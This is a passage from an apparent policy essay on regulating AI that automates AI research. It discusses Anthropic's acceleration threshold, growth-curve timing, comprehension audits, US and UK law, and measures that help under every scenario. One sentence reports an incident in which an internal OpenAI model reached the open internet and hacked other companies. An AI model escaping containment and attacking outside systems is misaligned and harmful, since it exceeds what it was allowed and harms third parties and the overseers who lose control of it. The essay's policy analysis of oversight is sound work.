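A rule can apply from a fixed date or only once some measurement passes a threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes in detail the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's safety policy. An Anthropic model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also meets it if a year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline pace, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that doubling, and further acceleration seems likely.

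The policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Anthropic said on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

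If growth is hyperbolic, it makes sense for policy to take expected progress into account. Suppose A starts out tripling every year, and a company waits until it has observed a full year with twice the usual progress in A. By then, about four years remain before the blowup if p is 1.1, six months if p is 1.5, and less than seven weeks if p is 2. Anthropic acknowledged on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

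A threshold based on expectations is harder for outsiders to check. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects and when, and its redactions kept METR from publishing the company's forecasts. Even past acceleration is open to dispute. METR thinks the models of July 2026 may already have crossed the threshold, although most relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking they had not.

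Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to slow down. Its policy calls for recording critical development activity, using AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and checking its models more systematically for signs of misalignment. These steps could make fast research safer, but none directly changes k, p, R or the length of a cycle. Anthropic lists more demanding measures only as recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following them alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's first filing similarly, as saying that AI that improves AI is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it.

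### Triggers or rules set in advance

Some researchers doubt that anyone can define a good trigger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger of an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project says that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached a milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones.

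*Comprehension Audits* proposes a trigger that does not require measuring growth. Independent auditors would ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, they would have to stop the work until they could. In the growth models' terms, human understanding would become an essential task that AI cannot take over, so research could not advance arbitrarily far beyond what the people in charge of it understand. The audits would cover only a sample of contributions, however. If one in ten would fail, auditors would need 22 audits for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure.

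Triggers are better if p is slightly above 1, because they restrict nothing until there is evidence of acceleration and still leave years to respond. If p is much larger, they leave too little time, and the main restrictions would have to be in force already. A nine-month waiting period is a reasonable compromise, since it applies from the start but has little effect until AI is doing much of the research.

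Better reporting would make either kind of rule easier to design. If companies reported their generation times for pretraining and reinforcement learning, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recommends, regulators could judge whether a long stretch of hyperbolic growth is possible. Cunningham and colleagues also want data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies and a breakdown of research spending. The spending breakdown would help show whether restricting chips would slow research much.

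### Current law and government positions

Existing law barely addresses any of these quantities. According to IFP, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading AI companies to publish safety frameworks that also cover models used only internally, but neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research. Neither would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

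Two bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use and give companies 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models shown to be capable of materially speeding up AI research.

The effect of mandatory evaluations before release would depend on the details. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined one such proposal and found that, under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and companies could go ahead if CAISI had not finished its evaluation by a deadline. It also noted that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, "critical" incidents still had no settled definition. Any rule that applies only at release would miss much of the software loop, because a company can use a model for research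 without ever releasing it.

The US government is unlikely to impose strict limits soon. On 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg (November 2026) reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* Earlier that month, Trump had said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters (November 2026) in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*

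*We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and checks would help under any growth curve. Human oversight could also limit AI's share of research, but only if the agreement specified what people must still do themselves.

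### The case against acting early

If growth is logistic and the plateau is harmless, slowing down only delays the medicines, discoveries and economic growth that the plateau would bring. IFP gives these benefits as a reason not to slow AI lightly. Its version of pacing would begin only after a threshold had been crossed. Companies would then move computing and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely, and progress could still be much faster than today.

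The evidence for strict limits is also weak. In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, changing one uncertain input moves the feedback's strength from well below the critical value to above it. They expect that political and regulatory constraints could slow AI deployment substantially even if the feedback passed that value.

A pause would also be hard to enforce, as companies might generate training data in advance or keep making their existing models cheaper to run. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States stopped, China would catch up in about a year, so a purely domestic slowdown could gain at most about that much time. An international agreement could gain years or decades, but it would need far stronger verification. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the project's own plan would delay superintelligence to 2040. Some members of the project think it would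 be good to slow AI aggressively today, while others are neutral or only weakly in favour.

These are good reasons not to impose a large, permanent cut in research on present evidence, but weaker reasons to delay preparing, because on a steep curve the same cut would achieve very little by the time the evidence was clear. IFP adds that a government caught unprepared might adopt a cruder policy, such as a ban on new data centres.

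### Measures that help under every model

Some measures are worth taking whether growth blows up, levels off or stays below the threshold. *Radical Optionality* recommends protecting employees who report dangers, sharing information about risks between governments, building the capacity to test models, and writing definitions that regulators can update quickly. Such definitions are particularly useful when the best measure of AI progress may change within a year. Investment in cybersecurity and biosecurity is also worthwhile in all three cases, because people will need those defences even if AI stops improving.

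Ways of verifying how companies use their chips would also be useful, since most of the stricter proposals depend on them. The AI Futures Project suggests testing these checks before enforcing any limit, so that a limit could take effect quickly if needed. Saving three months this way would preserve about a third of a government's warning time on the hyperbola with p = 1.5.
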